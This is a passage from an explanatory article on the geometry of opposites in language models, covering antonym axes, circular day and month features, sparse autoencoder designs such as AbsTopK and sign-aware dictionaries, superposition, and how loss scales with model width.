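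*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) suggests a simpler origin for the hierarchy, which is how often related words appear near one another. In word2vec, the largest principal components separate broad branches of WordNet, and smaller ones separate finer branches. The same pattern appears in language models, and it doesn't require exactly orthogonal directions. Park's whitening method applies only to the final layer and to single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to other layers and to names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth in the category of baseball players.

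### Detecting antonyms in general

All of these methods start from a contrast that the researcher has already named. In March 2026, Luisto instead looked for geometry common to all antonyms. He used the Stuttgart dataset, a collection of antonym and synonym pairs made up of adjectives, nouns and verbs. On the differences between the paired vectors, his linear classifier did no better than guessing, but his small neural network was clearly better. The network's accuracy depended on whether the words in the test pairs had also occurred in training pairs:

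| Embedding model | Width | Accuracy, new words | Accuracy, some words seen before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 300 | 65% | 81% |
| GloVe | 300 | 64% | 82% |
| BERT | 768 | 70% | 84% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 80% | 88% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | 85% | 91% |

The gap between the last two columns suggests that the network partly learned which words tend to occur in antonym pairs. On new words, accuracy rises with width, but the wider models are also newer and were trained differently, so width may not be the cause.

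Luisto also drew the differences on a plane with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. As controls, he added random pairs made by shuffling the words in the antonym pairs, and others made the same way from the synonym pairs. The points formed a swirl in which real antonym pairs lay mostly apart from shuffled ones. The swirl appeared in all the embedding models and with various UMAP settings. It disappeared when he measured distance by cosine instead of in a straight line, which suggests that the lengths of the differences matter as well as their directions.

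A small neural network that used the UMAP coordinates correctly classified 85% to 97% of pairs of new words. But UMAP had arranged the test pairs together with the training pairs, so the method can't classify a new pair on its own, and Luisto doesn't consider the scores directly comparable with those of ordinary classifiers. He has no explanation for the swirl.

### Days, months and other circles

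Some contrasts don't fit on one axis. January and July are opposites in a sense, and subtracting their vectors gives an axis from winter to summer in the northern hemisphere. April and October both lie in the middle of that axis, so it can't separate them. A circle can, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). On a circle of the seven days of the week, no day has an exact opposite, since the point opposite Monday lies between Thursday and Friday.

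In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped similar directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states down into features. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can be independent, so they may be two separate features. A month's two coordinates on a circle of radius 1 depend on each other, because their squares must add up to 1.

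They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They changed the starting day or month by moving the state to another point on the circle, and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire state. In Mistral, phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday on the circle.

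A model can have a circle and still be unable to use it for this task. GPT-2 had circles for days and months too, but correctly answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months. Engels and colleagues found few other such features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether these features are rare or their method missed some.

Representing the 12 months as a circle takes two dimensions, while giving each pair of opposite months a separate signed axis would take six. A researcher who tests only the January–July axis would find just one of the circle's two dimensions.

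### How the measurement can mislead

A large average vector can put almost every word on the same side of an axis. Suppose the temperature axis is (1, 0), the vocabulary has an average vector of (3, 4), and "ice" has the vector (2, 4). The dot product of "ice" with the axis is 2, which puts it on the hot side. Centring the vectors by subtracting the average changes "ice" to (−1, 0), and its dot product becomes −1. The axis doesn't change, because subtracting the same vector from "hot" and "cold" leaves their difference the same. If unrelated words nearly all have dot products of the same sign, the average vector may be the cause. Centring shifts all dot products by the same amount, so their correlations with human ratings don't reveal the problem.

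Word frequency can also get mixed into an axis. One of the 27 contrasts in the first study by Park and colleagues ran from common to uncommon words, using near-synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible", and it had a direction like the others. If the hot word in most pairs is more common than the cold one, the temperature axis will partly measure frequency, and rare words with neutral meanings will cluster at the cold end. For example, if the axis is 0.8 times temperature plus 0.6 times frequency, a rare word with a frequency value of −1 and no relation to temperature would score −0.6 and appear cold. The problem is smaller if each pole has the more common word in about half the pairs.

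With too few pairs, the axis depends heavily on which pairs the researcher chose. A simple way to check this is to estimate the axis separately from each half of the list and compare the results. In the example where each difference has a cosine of 0.4 with the true axis, two axes based on five pairs each would have a cosine of about 0.49 with each other, compared with about 0.90 for two axes based on 50 pairs each. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped some scales, such as deserving–undeserving, because they couldn't find enough antonym pairs.

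Finally, an axis always partly fits the word pairs used to estimate it. In a space with many dimensions, the difference vectors of ten random word pairs are nearly orthogonal, yet each has a cosine of about 1/√10, or 0.32, with their average. A new random pair would have a cosine of only about 0.03 with that average in 1,000 dimensions. In the invented example, an axis based on ten genuine temperature pairs has a cosine of 0.32 with a new temperature pair. A cosine of that size is therefore evidence of a real axis only if the pair was not used to estimate the axis.

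## How sparse autoencoders count opposites

An axis built from word pairs tests one contrast the researcher has already chosen. To list a model's features without choosing them first, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes a coefficient for every dictionary entry, using a dot product and a bias, and sets most of the coefficients to 0. A decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its coefficient and adds the results to a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to bring these sums close to the original states. Published counts of a model's "features" are often counts of these dictionary entries.

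Most sparse autoencoders allow only coefficients of 0 or more. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients, and JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold. Under either rule, a contrast usually needs two entries. Suppose the first number in a state stands for "is a person" and the second for gender, so that "man" has the state (3, 1) and "woman" has (3, −1). With the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), the man's coefficients are 3 and 1, but the woman's would have to be 3 and −1. Without negative coefficients, the closest the autoencoder can get to "woman" is (3, 0), which omits gender. Adding a third entry, (0, −1), lets it represent "woman" exactly, with a coefficient of 3 on the first entry and 1 on the third.

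The constant vector offers a way around this. If it is (0, −1), "woman" has a gender coefficient of 0 and "man" has a coefficient of 2. But a text about soup, with a gender value of 0, then has a coefficient of 1, so the gender entry would be active almost all the time, which training discourages.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that the best non-negative dictionary gives one entry to a quantity that is absent from more than half of the inputs, and two exactly opposite entries to any other quantity. For example, if the constant is set to a typical level of formality, one entry can store "more formal than usual" and the other "less formal than usual". Opposite entries can therefore come from a single property that varies in degree. In trained autoencoders, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that most entries active on more than 30% of tokens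 have a nearly exact opposite in the dictionary.

### Keeping the largest coefficients of either sign

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values. If the coefficients are 0.9, −1.4, 0.3 and −0.2 and k = 2, TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.3, while AbsTopK keeps −1.4 and 0.9. In one of the paper's examples, which uses pairs of sentences that differ only in "man" or "woman", a single entry has a positive coefficient for "man" and a negative one for "woman".

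They compared the three methods on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, using dictionaries 16 times as large as the model's width. AbsTopK reconstructed the states more accurately than the other two at most levels of sparsity. They also tested whether deleting dictionary entries can remove a misleading correlation. For example, a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman may learn to use gender to predict profession. The score is the share of the possible improvement achieved by deleting a few entries. AbsTopK scored highest at all eight layers tested. On a simpler test of how well a few entries identify a known concept, it came first at six layers and last at two.

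The steering experiment fixed one entry's coefficient and measured how safely the model handled harmful requests (HarmBench) and how much general knowledge it kept (MMLU). The table shows results for layer 18 of Qwen3 4B. The last row uses the difference between the average states of two sets of labelled examples.

| Method | HarmBench | MMLU | Correlation removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 | – |
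| TopK | 78.2 | 75.2 | 0.26 |
| JumpReLU | 79.1 | 75.0 | 0.28 |
| AbsTopK | 81.3 | 75.9 | 0.35 |
| Difference of averages | 80.6 | 75.8 | – |

In the other three settings, the difference of averages scored higher than AbsTopK on HarmBench by at most one point, so the labelled method is still about as good.

All the dictionaries for a given model had the same number of entries, but a signed entry covers two directions, so the comparison favours AbsTopK by giving it up to twice as many directions. Its advantage in reconstruction also seems unreliable. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), switching from TopK to AbsTopK reduced the error by 30% to 40% on some artificial data but increased it on states from language and vision models, possibly because of differences in training. But the signed dictionaries were more stable.

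### Half as many entries

If signs save entries, a signed dictionary should match a non-negative one twice its size. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a different signed method. An entry's coefficient is 0 when its input falls in a dead zone around 0, positive when the input is above the zone, and negative when it is below. If a share p of N features come in exact opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs only N(1 − p/2) entries. For 32,768 features, that is 29,491 entries if a fifth are paired and 16,384 if all are.

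On artificial data with 128 signed axes in 512 dimensions, each active in 5% of samples, a sign-aware dictionary with 128 entries matched a non-negative one with 256. Both had a mean squared error of 0.00996. A non-negative dictionary with 128 entries had an error of 0.0130 and recovered almost none of the negative side. The sign-aware dictionary may lose this advantage when the axes overlap heavily. With 16 axes in a plane and at least two of them active, fewer than 5% of the pairs ended up in a single entry with the right sign on both sides.

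Wieciech and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, both with d = 2,048, with about 64 active entries per token. The activations came from three sites in a middle layer: the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream. The table shows the R² of a sign-aware dictionary with 16,384 entries minus the R² of a non-negative dictionary of either size.

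| Model and site | Against 32,768 entries | Against 16,384 entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | +0.017 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | +0.0001 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | +0.013 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.002 |

The sign-aware dictionary matches a non-negative one twice its size. But the two columns are nearly the same, so the non-negative dictionary performed almost as well at half the size. Many of its entries were dead, meaning they never became active. At the MLP of Pythia-1B, 74% of the 32,768 entries were dead, which leaves about 8,600 in use, compared with about 16,350 in the sign-aware dictionary. The experiment shows that the sign-aware method wastes fewer entries, but it is poor evidence that half of a model's features are the opposites of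 the other half.

A blinded check of the entries' meanings supports the same conclusion. The team gave two language-model judges unlabeled text samples from each side of 150 sign-aware entries that were active on both sides. Of the 135 entries on which the judges agreed, only two (1.5%) had sides with opposite meanings. One of these contrasted concrete, countable plural nouns with abstract ones. The judges called the two sides unrelated for 64% of the entries, compared with 65% when sides were paired at random. AbsTopK entries and nearly opposite pairs of non-negative entries did no better. The judges weren't very reliable, and they could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the entries, so clear opposites may be somewhat more common than 1.5%. Still, training favors combining features that rarely occur together, whether or not a human reader would consider them opposites.

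Positive and negative coefficients on a signed entry had opposite effects on the model's output. The researchers set each coefficient to a strongly positive and then a strongly negative value, and compared the changes in the log-probabilities of all possible next words. A score of 1 means exactly opposite changes. Sign-aware entries averaged 0.83, and AbsTopK entries scored about the same. Nearly opposite pairs of non-negative entries scored between −0.38 and −0.71, so steering with either entry changed the predictions in broadly the same way. A signed entry is therefore better for steering in two directions, even when no one knows what the directions mean.

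### One entry, two "recovered" features

Researchers often check a dictionary by looking for an entry whose direction matches a known feature, ignoring the sign. In July 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* showed how this check can fail for antipodal pairs. The paper used a TopK autoencoder with 128 entries, trained on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. All 22 features had a match with an absolute cosine of at least 0.9.

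Features 1 and 8 lay in opposite directions, and both matched entry 78, feature 8 with an absolute cosine of 0.9997. Yet entry 78 was never active in 500 samples that contained only feature 8, because representing that feature would have required a negative coefficient. Deleting the entry had no effect on feature 8. When feature 1 was present instead, the entry was always active, and deleting it changed the output for feature 1 by 535 times as much as the average for the other features.

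Entry 78, the match for feature 8, could still be used to steer that feature. Forcing the entry to a negative value, which the encoder never does, raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times as much as the average for the other features. But a monitoring tool that watched entry 78 would never detect feature 8.

Features 0 and 5 shared another entry in the same way, so the 22 "recovered" features had at most 20 entries between them. A third antipodal pair in the same network evidently had two entries, since each feature activated its match. One dictionary can represent some contrasts with one entry and others with two. The audit recorded only the closest entry for each feature, so it may have missed a slightly less exact entry that responds to feature 8.

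The same audit looked for 83 concepts in a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. Only seven had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those matches was never active when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Why keep the poles separate

Non-negative codes have an advantage if later layers use the two poles for different purposes. A neuron with a ReLU responds to only one side of an axis. If t is the temperature, one neuron could compute ReLU(t − 0.5) and make "careful" more likely after "The soup is hot", while another computes ReLU(−t − 0.5) and makes "reheat" more likely for cold soup. Deleting a non-negative entry for hot would disable only the warning, whereas deleting a signed temperature entry would disable both effects.

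Neurons whose output can be negative raise the same issue. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, and the two descriptions often have little to do with each other. For one neuron in layer 31, the positive side is associated with the word "applications" and the negative side with conjunctions such as "but", a difference that a single label for the whole neuron would hide.

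Merging two poles into one signed entry also loses information unless they are exact opposites. Wieciech and colleagues calculate the loss for two features of equal weight that are never active together. If the cosine c between their directions is at most 0, the best signed entry loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This loss is 0 for c = −1, a quarter for c = −0.5 and half for c = 0. For example, if a model stores sweet along (1, 0) and bitter along (0, 1), the best signed entry is (0.71, −0.71), which reconstructs sweet as (0.5, −0.5).

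A researcher can get both advantages by training a signed dictionary and then describing and testing the two sides of each entry separately. The number of entries is then a different measure from the number of sides in use, so a researcher who reports a feature count should say which one it is.

### From dictionary size to width

Counting each contrast twice instead of once can at most double a feature count, and other choices can change it by more. The researcher sets the size of the dictionary before training, so the count partly reflects that choice. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries for GPT-2. In the larger dictionary, 657 entries had no close match in the smaller one, while many of the rest closely resembled entries in the smaller one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*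 (2025), autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values learned less similar sets of features as the dictionaries grew.

A sparse autoencoder can split one property across many entries. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found ten features that all track how many characters a line of text already contains. One is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that this tends to happen with properties that lie on a curve, such as temperature, age or the days of the week. An autoencoder could represent the whole curve with a few shared entries, but it often uses many partly redundant ones that each cover a small part of it. For example, the months form a two-dimensional circle but could take up twelve entries.

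Other entries merge several properties. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that entries mix correlated features when the number of active entries is set too high or too low. In the GPT-2 audit, one entry was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, although most of these matches were weak. Shi and colleagues caution that even when all of a dictionary's entries are in use, it needs further tests before anyone can treat those entries as the model's features.

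For these reasons, dictionary size is weak evidence of how many dimensions a model needs. If directions may overlap, counting contrasts twice adds little to the estimated width, because the necessary width grows only with the logarithm of the number of directions. The number of active features matters far more, but in a TopK or AbsTopK autoencoder the researcher chooses that number too. Zhu and colleagues set it to about a tenth of each model's width, so it can't show how much width the model needs.

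## How error falls as width grows

Researchers can train networks of different widths and compare their errors instead of counting features. Geometry can show that a code exists at a given width, but the code is only useful if training finds it, and these experiments test whether it does.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that if a network stores most of its features with overlap, its loss (the error that training minimises) falls as 1/d, where d is the width. The false signal one feature produces in another is proportional to the cosine between their directions, so the squared error is proportional to the squared cosine, which averages 1/d for random directions. If one feature is active at strength 1, reading any other feature with a plain dot product gives a mean squared error of 1/256 at d = 256 and 1/512 at d = 512. A bias and a ReLU remove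 part of this error, but doubling the width still halves what remains.

Language models minimise a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token. Suppose the final state points exactly along the correct token's output vector. Every other token then gets a score proportional to its cosine with that vector. For a small score x, the exponential in the softmax is about 1 + x + x²/2. The x terms largely cancel, since some cosines are positive and others negative, but the x² terms all add to the loss, and their average is proportional to 1/d. This assumes that the output vectors don't get longer as d grows, which Liu and colleagues confirmed in open models.

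### Storing every feature or only the common ones

The argument was tested on networks of the kind that Elhage and colleagues used, with 10,240 features, an average of one active at a time, and widths from 8 to 1,024. Two training settings controlled how many features each network stored. One pulled every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network stored all the features, with overlapping vectors. The other used ordinary weight decay, and the network stored only the most common features, roughly as many as its width.

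When the network stored all features by letting them overlap, the loss was proportional to 1/dᵃ, where d is the width and a was 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different patterns of feature frequency. When the network stored only the common features, the loss was the total frequency of the ignored features times their mean squared strength, so it depended heavily on the pattern. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the exponent a is α − 1. With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%, compared with 50% when all features overlap.

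Very uneven frequencies change the exponent even when the network stores every feature. At most about d²/2 directions can keep their overlaps with each other near 1/√d, and any further features crowd together with larger overlaps. The total frequency of those crowded features falls as 1/d^(2(α − 1)). In the trained networks, the exponent was about 1 for α up to 1.5 and about 2(α − 1) above that. Liu and colleagues observed this rule but didn't derive it.

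### The width at which training stops dropping features

In the 2025 experiments, the researchers chose a setting that made the network store every feature. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) let training determine whether the network did so. Their main experiment used 10,000 equally common and equally important features, with an average of k = 50 active at a time.

In narrow networks, some features had vectors of length around 1, and the rest had vectors of length almost 0, which means the network had dropped them. Nothing in the data distinguished the two groups, so the choice of which features to keep was presumably random. Wider networks dropped fewer features, and from about d = 350 all the feature vectors had nearly the same length. The loss fell slowly with width up to this point and roughly as 1/d beyond it.

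The critical width follows from comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of storing it. Active features in this experiment have random strengths between 0 and 2, with a mean square of 4/3. A dropped feature always reads as 0, so it costs 4/3 each time it is active, whatever the width. The cost of a stored feature has several parts:

1. With k active features, the interference in each readout has a mean square of (4/3)k/d.
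2. A feature is absent about n/k times as often as it is present, so removing false signals from absent features is worth a large negative bias. The best bias is about √(2 ln(n/k)) times the typical interference.
3. The bias also lowers the reading when the feature is active. Longer vectors can make up for the average reduction, but strengths vary, so a quarter of the squared error remains. That is ¼ × 2 ln(n/k) × (4/3)k/d, or (2/3)(k/d) ln(n/k).
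4. The stored feature also interferes with all the others, which costs the same amount again. The total is (4/3)(k/d) ln(n/k) each time the feature is active.

Storing costs the same as dropping when

d = k ln(n/k)

For n = 10,000 and k = 50, the formula gives 50 × 5.3, or about 265 dimensions, somewhat below the 350 at which the trained networks clearly stored everything. The calculation assumes that interference is small, but at d = 265 its typical size is 0.5, half the average strength of an active feature. The constant in front of the formula also depends on how feature strengths are distributed.

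The same comparison gives the share of features stored at smaller widths, and the loss at every width:

| Width d | Features stored | Loss compared with storing none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66 | 25% | 88% |
| 132 | 50% | 75% |
| 265 | 100% | 50% |
| 530 | 100% | 25% |
| 1,060 | 100% | 13% |

These figures are approximate. In the trained networks, the number of features per dimension increased with width up to the critical width, so narrow networks stored fewer features than the table suggests, though still more than they had dimensions.

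The critical width is roughly proportional to k, while the width needed for guarantees that cover every combination of active features grows almost as k². The critical width can grow more slowly because training minimises the average error, which can be low even if rare combinations have large errors. With a million features and 100 active, the formula gives a critical width of 921 dimensions. Even above the critical width, where all the features are stored, the readings contain errors. The loss is proportional to 1/d and grows roughly as k², because more features are active and each suffers more interference. Liu and colleagues found a loss roughly proportional to k, but in smaller networks with unequal frequencies and at most about seven active features.

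### Uneven frequencies

Guo and colleagues also varied how common the features were. In one experiment with ten active features on average, the most common feature was about five times as common as the average one. Uneven frequencies raised the critical width but lowered the loss. The networks stored common features first and gave them a larger share of the dimensions, so these features had the least interference.

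A rough extension of the cost comparison shows why rare features come last. A rarer feature is absent more often, so it needs a larger bias, which costs more each time the feature is active. If a feature is active in a fraction p of inputs, and the others are as before, storing it is worthwhile when

d > (k/2) × (ln(1/p) + ln(n/k))

With n = 10,000 and k = 50, a feature active in one input in 200 still needs 265 dimensions, while a feature active in one input in a million needs about 478. The true difference is probably larger, because this calculation ignores the extra space that common features take up.

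When feature frequencies are very uneven, with an exponent above about 1, the sharp division between stored and dropped features disappears, and the vectors get gradually shorter from common features to rare ones. Word frequencies have an exponent of about 1. If the features inside a language model follow a similar pattern, many rare ones may be stored weakly rather than dropped.

### Missing or blurred contrasts

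These results suggest that a narrow model can fail on opposites in two ways. It may have an axis for a contrast but read it inaccurately because of interference, or it may have no axis for that contrast. Hot and cold appear often, so storing that contrast is useful even in a narrow model. Windward and leeward are much rarer, so a narrow model could represent that a text is about sailing and wind but not which side of the island it describes.

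Averaging over many texts could distinguish these failures. Suppose windward is stored as +1 and leeward as −1, with a typical interference of 0.5. A single reading is unreliable, but the average over 100 varied texts has a typical error of 0.05, so the two poles would separate clearly. If the contrast is missing, both averages would be near 0. The texts would have to be free of other clues, such as rain on the windward side, because a probe might detect those instead of the contrast.

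The idea that a narrow language model would lose a rare contrast in this way is an inference from toy networks. In the closest test, *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained five "student" models to imitate the predictions of Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. The students had widths from 128 to 1,024 and the same number of layers as Pythia-410M.

Sarkar and Deka estimated a critical width of 1,065 for the original model. Their formula is equivalent to k ln(n/k), where n is the number of features. They took n = 28,665 and k = 218 from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's dictionary had 32,768 entries, so its size largely determined n. Doubling n with the same k would raise the critical width to about 1,216. By their estimate, the narrowest student had room for only 12% of the original's features.

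The researchers then tested whether linear probes could still detect six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French, contains code or is about sports. All six remained detectable in the narrowest student. Accuracy for sports fell by 2.4 percentage points, and accuracy for code rose by 2.9. This fits the prediction that narrow models keep common features, but the researchers didn't probe any rare features or pairs of opposites, so the features that narrow models supposedly lose are still hypothetical.

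The students' errors are also weak evidence for a limit set by width. Their predictions differed from the original's by 1.32 nats per token at d = 128 and 0.59 at d = 1,024 (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). But a student as wide as the original should be able to match it almost exactly. Each student trained on about 490 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the original's training, so unfinished training may account for much of the gap at every width. The narrowest student also had only 18 million parameters, while the widest had 405 million.

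### From toy networks to language models

Liu and colleagues looked for the 1/d pattern in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C/dᵃ + constant

with the same C and a for all models, and a separate constant for each combination of family and collection. That makes 18 fitted parameters. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results. Both are close to 1, though about two standard errors below it.

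The output vectors gave some support for the proposed mechanism. None had a length near 0, so the models had not dropped any tokens. The mean squared cosine between the vectors fell roughly as 1/d, with a lot of scatter. Guha's figures for input embeddings fit less well, because the squared overlap falls much more slowly than 1/d from TinyLlama to Llama 3.1 405B.

Wider models usually also have more layers and parameters. In the Chinchilla models, doubling the width came with about 5.7 times as many parameters. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that depth has a separate effect, with loss falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

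Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate these effects. Using 235 Chinchilla training runs, they fitted

loss = 1,084/T^(1/3) + 381/d + 2.98/L + 1.785

where T is the number of training tokens and L is the number of layers. The width term is 0.37 nats at d = 1,024 and 0.09 at d = 4,096. The difference of 0.28 nats means that the wider model gives the correct token about 32% more probability on average (as a geometric mean). When the researchers fitted the exponents too, they got 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for data.

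This is better evidence than the first fit because it has separate terms for depth and data. The Pythia models gave a larger width coefficient, 539 ± 52, but that fit estimated three numbers from only six models. Neither fit can separate the room for storing features from the capacity to compute with them, because doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters even at a fixed depth. Godey and Artzi came closer to isolating width by compressing only the input to the output layer, but their experiment did not test the effect of width in the other layers.

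An exponent near 1 could have causes other than interference. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors. Averaging those errors gives a loss proportional to 1/width even if no features overlap, although the researchers think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. Dropped features could also produce a similar exponent. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature were proportional to 1/i^1.9, a network of width d that stored only the d most common features would have an exponent of 0.9. Liu and colleagues argue against this explanation because token frequencies have an exponent near 1, but a model's internal features need not follow the same pattern.

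Shi and colleagues similarly point out that overlaps between the output vectors don't identify what limits the loss in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how changing the width or the feature statistics affects the loss. A successful prediction would be much stronger evidence than another matching exponent.

Correlations between features make it even harder to apply results from toy networks to language models. Guo and colleagues studied a simple kind of correlation, in which the number of active features varies more between inputs than it would by chance. This raised both the critical width and the loss. But in the extreme case, where all features are always active together at the same strength, a single dimension can store them all. Correlations in text are more specific, and the overlap between words such as "Christmas" and "December" can even help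 a network recover them. The 1/d pattern may well hold despite such correlations, but there is little reason to expect the toy formula for the critical width to be accurate for a language model.

### Small models that get worse during training

Earlier work linked narrow models to a different problem. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) studied saturation, in which a small model's performance drops late in training and then levels off. They found that models with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions tended to develop degenerate internal representations at this stage, and attributed the problem to the softmax bottleneck.

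*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) restates the lemma behind this explanation. The ideal output table can be written as a sum of independent patterns of different strengths. A table of rank d can keep at most d of them, so its squared error is at least the sum of the squares of all but the d largest strengths. If the strengths are 5, 3 and 1, a table of rank 2 has a squared error of at least 1. The lemma can't explain saturation by itself. Width stays the same throughout training, so the limit it sets can explain why a model stops improving but not why it gets worse.

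Later evidence suggests that narrow models don't have to saturate. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared very small models trained for an extremely long time. Pythia-14M got worse as the effective rank of its output table (roughly, the number of directions the table uses) dropped sharply. OLMo-14M, trained under the same conditions, neither got worse nor lost effective rank. In another small OLMo model, effective rank fell a lot but more gradually, and loss did not rise. Saturation may therefore come from how a model is trained or from other parts of its architecture, and a width of 1,000 is not a general threshold for avoiding it.

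## Choosing the width of a model

Suppose a designer wants a model to track a million features, with 100 active at once, and to give equal probability to any 50 plausible next words. In symbols, n = 1,000,000, k = 100 and s = 50. The designer accepts readout errors of up to ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of δ = 0.01. For this one specification, the formulas from the earlier sections give widths from 100 to 2.6 million:

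| Requirement | Formula | Width d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any 50 words can be equally likely | 2s | 100 |
| Training stores every feature | k ln(n/k), up to a constant | 920 |
| A threshold tells present from absent features in typical texts | k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))² | 6,900 |
| The typical readout error is 0.1 | k/0.1² | 10,000 |
| All readouts are within ε for one combination fixed in advance | (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) | 15,300 |
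| All readouts are within ε for every combination | (2k²/ε²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ)) | 2.6 million |

The last figure is useless, because a million orthogonal directions fit into a million dimensions without interfering. The polynomial arrangement does better than random directions. With 512 blocks of 512 positions and polynomials of degree at most 2, it provides 134 million directions with a coherence of 2/512, so 100 active features cause an error of at most 0.39. But it takes 262,144 dimensions, 16 times the width of Llama 3.1 405B. A guarantee for every combination of features makes sense only when a readout must be reliable on any text, for example when users may choose their words to fool a monitoring tool.

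For ordinary text, a width of 920 dimensions matters most for rare contrasts such as windward and leeward, which a narrower model may drop. In the toy calculation, a model of that width still has half the loss of a network that stores no features. Reducing the loss to an eighth of that network's takes about 3,700 dimensions.

The width of 10,000 is for representing intermediate values. If "slightly warm" is 0.3 on the temperature axis, the typical error of 0.1 at d = 10,000 flips its sign in about 0.1% of cases, compared with 2.7% at d = 4,096. A model that only has to distinguish hot from cold can be much narrower.

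The output layer needs at least 100 dimensions, even with ideal output vectors. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and still struggled with two words on the diagonal of a parallelogram, so a model that meets the minimum may still have this problem.

The number of active features, k, affects the required width far more than the total number of features does. With a billion features instead of a million, the training threshold rises only from 920 to about 1,600, and the width for a typical error of 0.1 stays at 10,000. With a million features but 200 active instead of 100, the two widths rise to 1,700 and 20,000. k is also hard to measure, since researchers who train TopK autoencoders choose it themselves. For a language model, the table therefore gives a rough lower limit on width, and how far to exceed it depends on the budget.

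### What width costs

A standard layer has about 12d² parameters. Attention uses four d-by-d tables, and the MLP's tables together have about 8d² entries. With L layers, a vocabulary of V tokens, and separate tables for embeddings and output vectors, the total is

N ≈ 12Ld² + 2Vd

Doubling the width quadruples the parameters in the layers and doubles those in the two token tables. Doubling the depth only doubles the parameters in the layers. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute grows nearly in proportion to the number of parameters. If the number of parameters in the layers is fixed, halving the width allows four times as many layers.

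At a similar parameter count, a deeper model needs more computation and memory, and takes longer to run. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models of about 400 million parameters, from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the deepest model needed about 4.4 trillion operations, compared with 3.0 trillion for the shallowest. Its key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens for reuse, was more than twice as large, because the cache's size is proportional to Ld, the number of layers times the width, which rises from 19,456 to 44,800. Processing time grew even faster than the operation count, because layers have to run one after another and GPUs handle small tables less efficiently.

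A wide model therefore runs faster than a deep one of the same size, but a model can be too wide even at a fixed depth. In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. For a given size, they kept the number of layers fixed and offset extra width by using fewer attention heads, the units that look up information from earlier tokens. Wider models generated text faster, but as width increased, the loss fell and then rose. It was lowest at nearly the same value of d/√N for each of three model sizes. Their best 3-billion-parameter design was up to 42% faster than Llama 3.2 3B's and slightly more accurate.

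### Wider or deeper

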